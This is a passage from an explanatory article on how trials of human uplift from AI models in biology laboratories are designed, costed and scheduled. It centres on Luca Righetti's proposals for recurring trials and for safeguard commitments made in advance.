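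Novices are easier to study than experts because researchers can recruit many people with similarly little experience and randomly assign them to work with or without a model. Experts are harder to compare, since a postdoctoral researcher and the head of a laboratory may both count as experts but differ enormously in skill. One way to handle this variation is a crossover trial, in which each expert does one task with a model and a matched task without it, in random order. This removes differences between people from the comparison, but the two tasks must be equally difficult, and what an expert learns from the first can affect their performance on the second.

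Luca Righetti, who helped run the Active Site trial, lists further difficulties in an essay for METR. Teams of experts are hard to recruit, success is hard to define when the work is new, and potentially dangerous research needs closer supervision. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting such trials now because the methods will take time to develop. In the meantime, trials that include people with an undergraduate degree in biology would cover a fairly large and fairly capable group, and would show whether uplift rises or falls with training.

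### How often to run trials

Companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, according to Righetti. A trial like Active Site's takes far longer, and no company is likely to delay every release for one.

The trials that Righetti proposes running every six months would therefore be separate from model releases and provide a check on the quicker tests that companies use. If governments needed constant evidence, researchers could keep one trial open indefinitely and recruit new participants as new models appeared.

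Righetti compares the Active Site trial's cost of $1.9 million with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Developers can rerun a benchmark on every new model, but models now beat experts on most benchmarks within months, after which the tests can no longer show that a model is safe. Two trials a year at that price would cost $3.8 million. AI companies could share the cost, or government institutes could run the trials, if they could find enough people to manage them.

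The proposal has a statistical weakness because each trial provides only one point of comparison between test scores and laboratory success. Researchers would need several before they could say what score should cause alarm, which could take years at two trials a year. They could collect them faster by giving different models to different groups in the same trial, but the groups might be too small. Dividing 153 participants among three groups would leave 51 in each, too few to detect anything except a very large effect at the success rates seen so far.

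Righetti also urges companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, since the current filters for biological content probably took months to build. Companies should also decide in advance which results would make them strengthen those safeguards. They could follow the example of the forecasting survey, whose respondents said beforehand how much a fivefold effect would change their estimates. A company that published such a commitment would find it harder to dismiss an inconvenient result.
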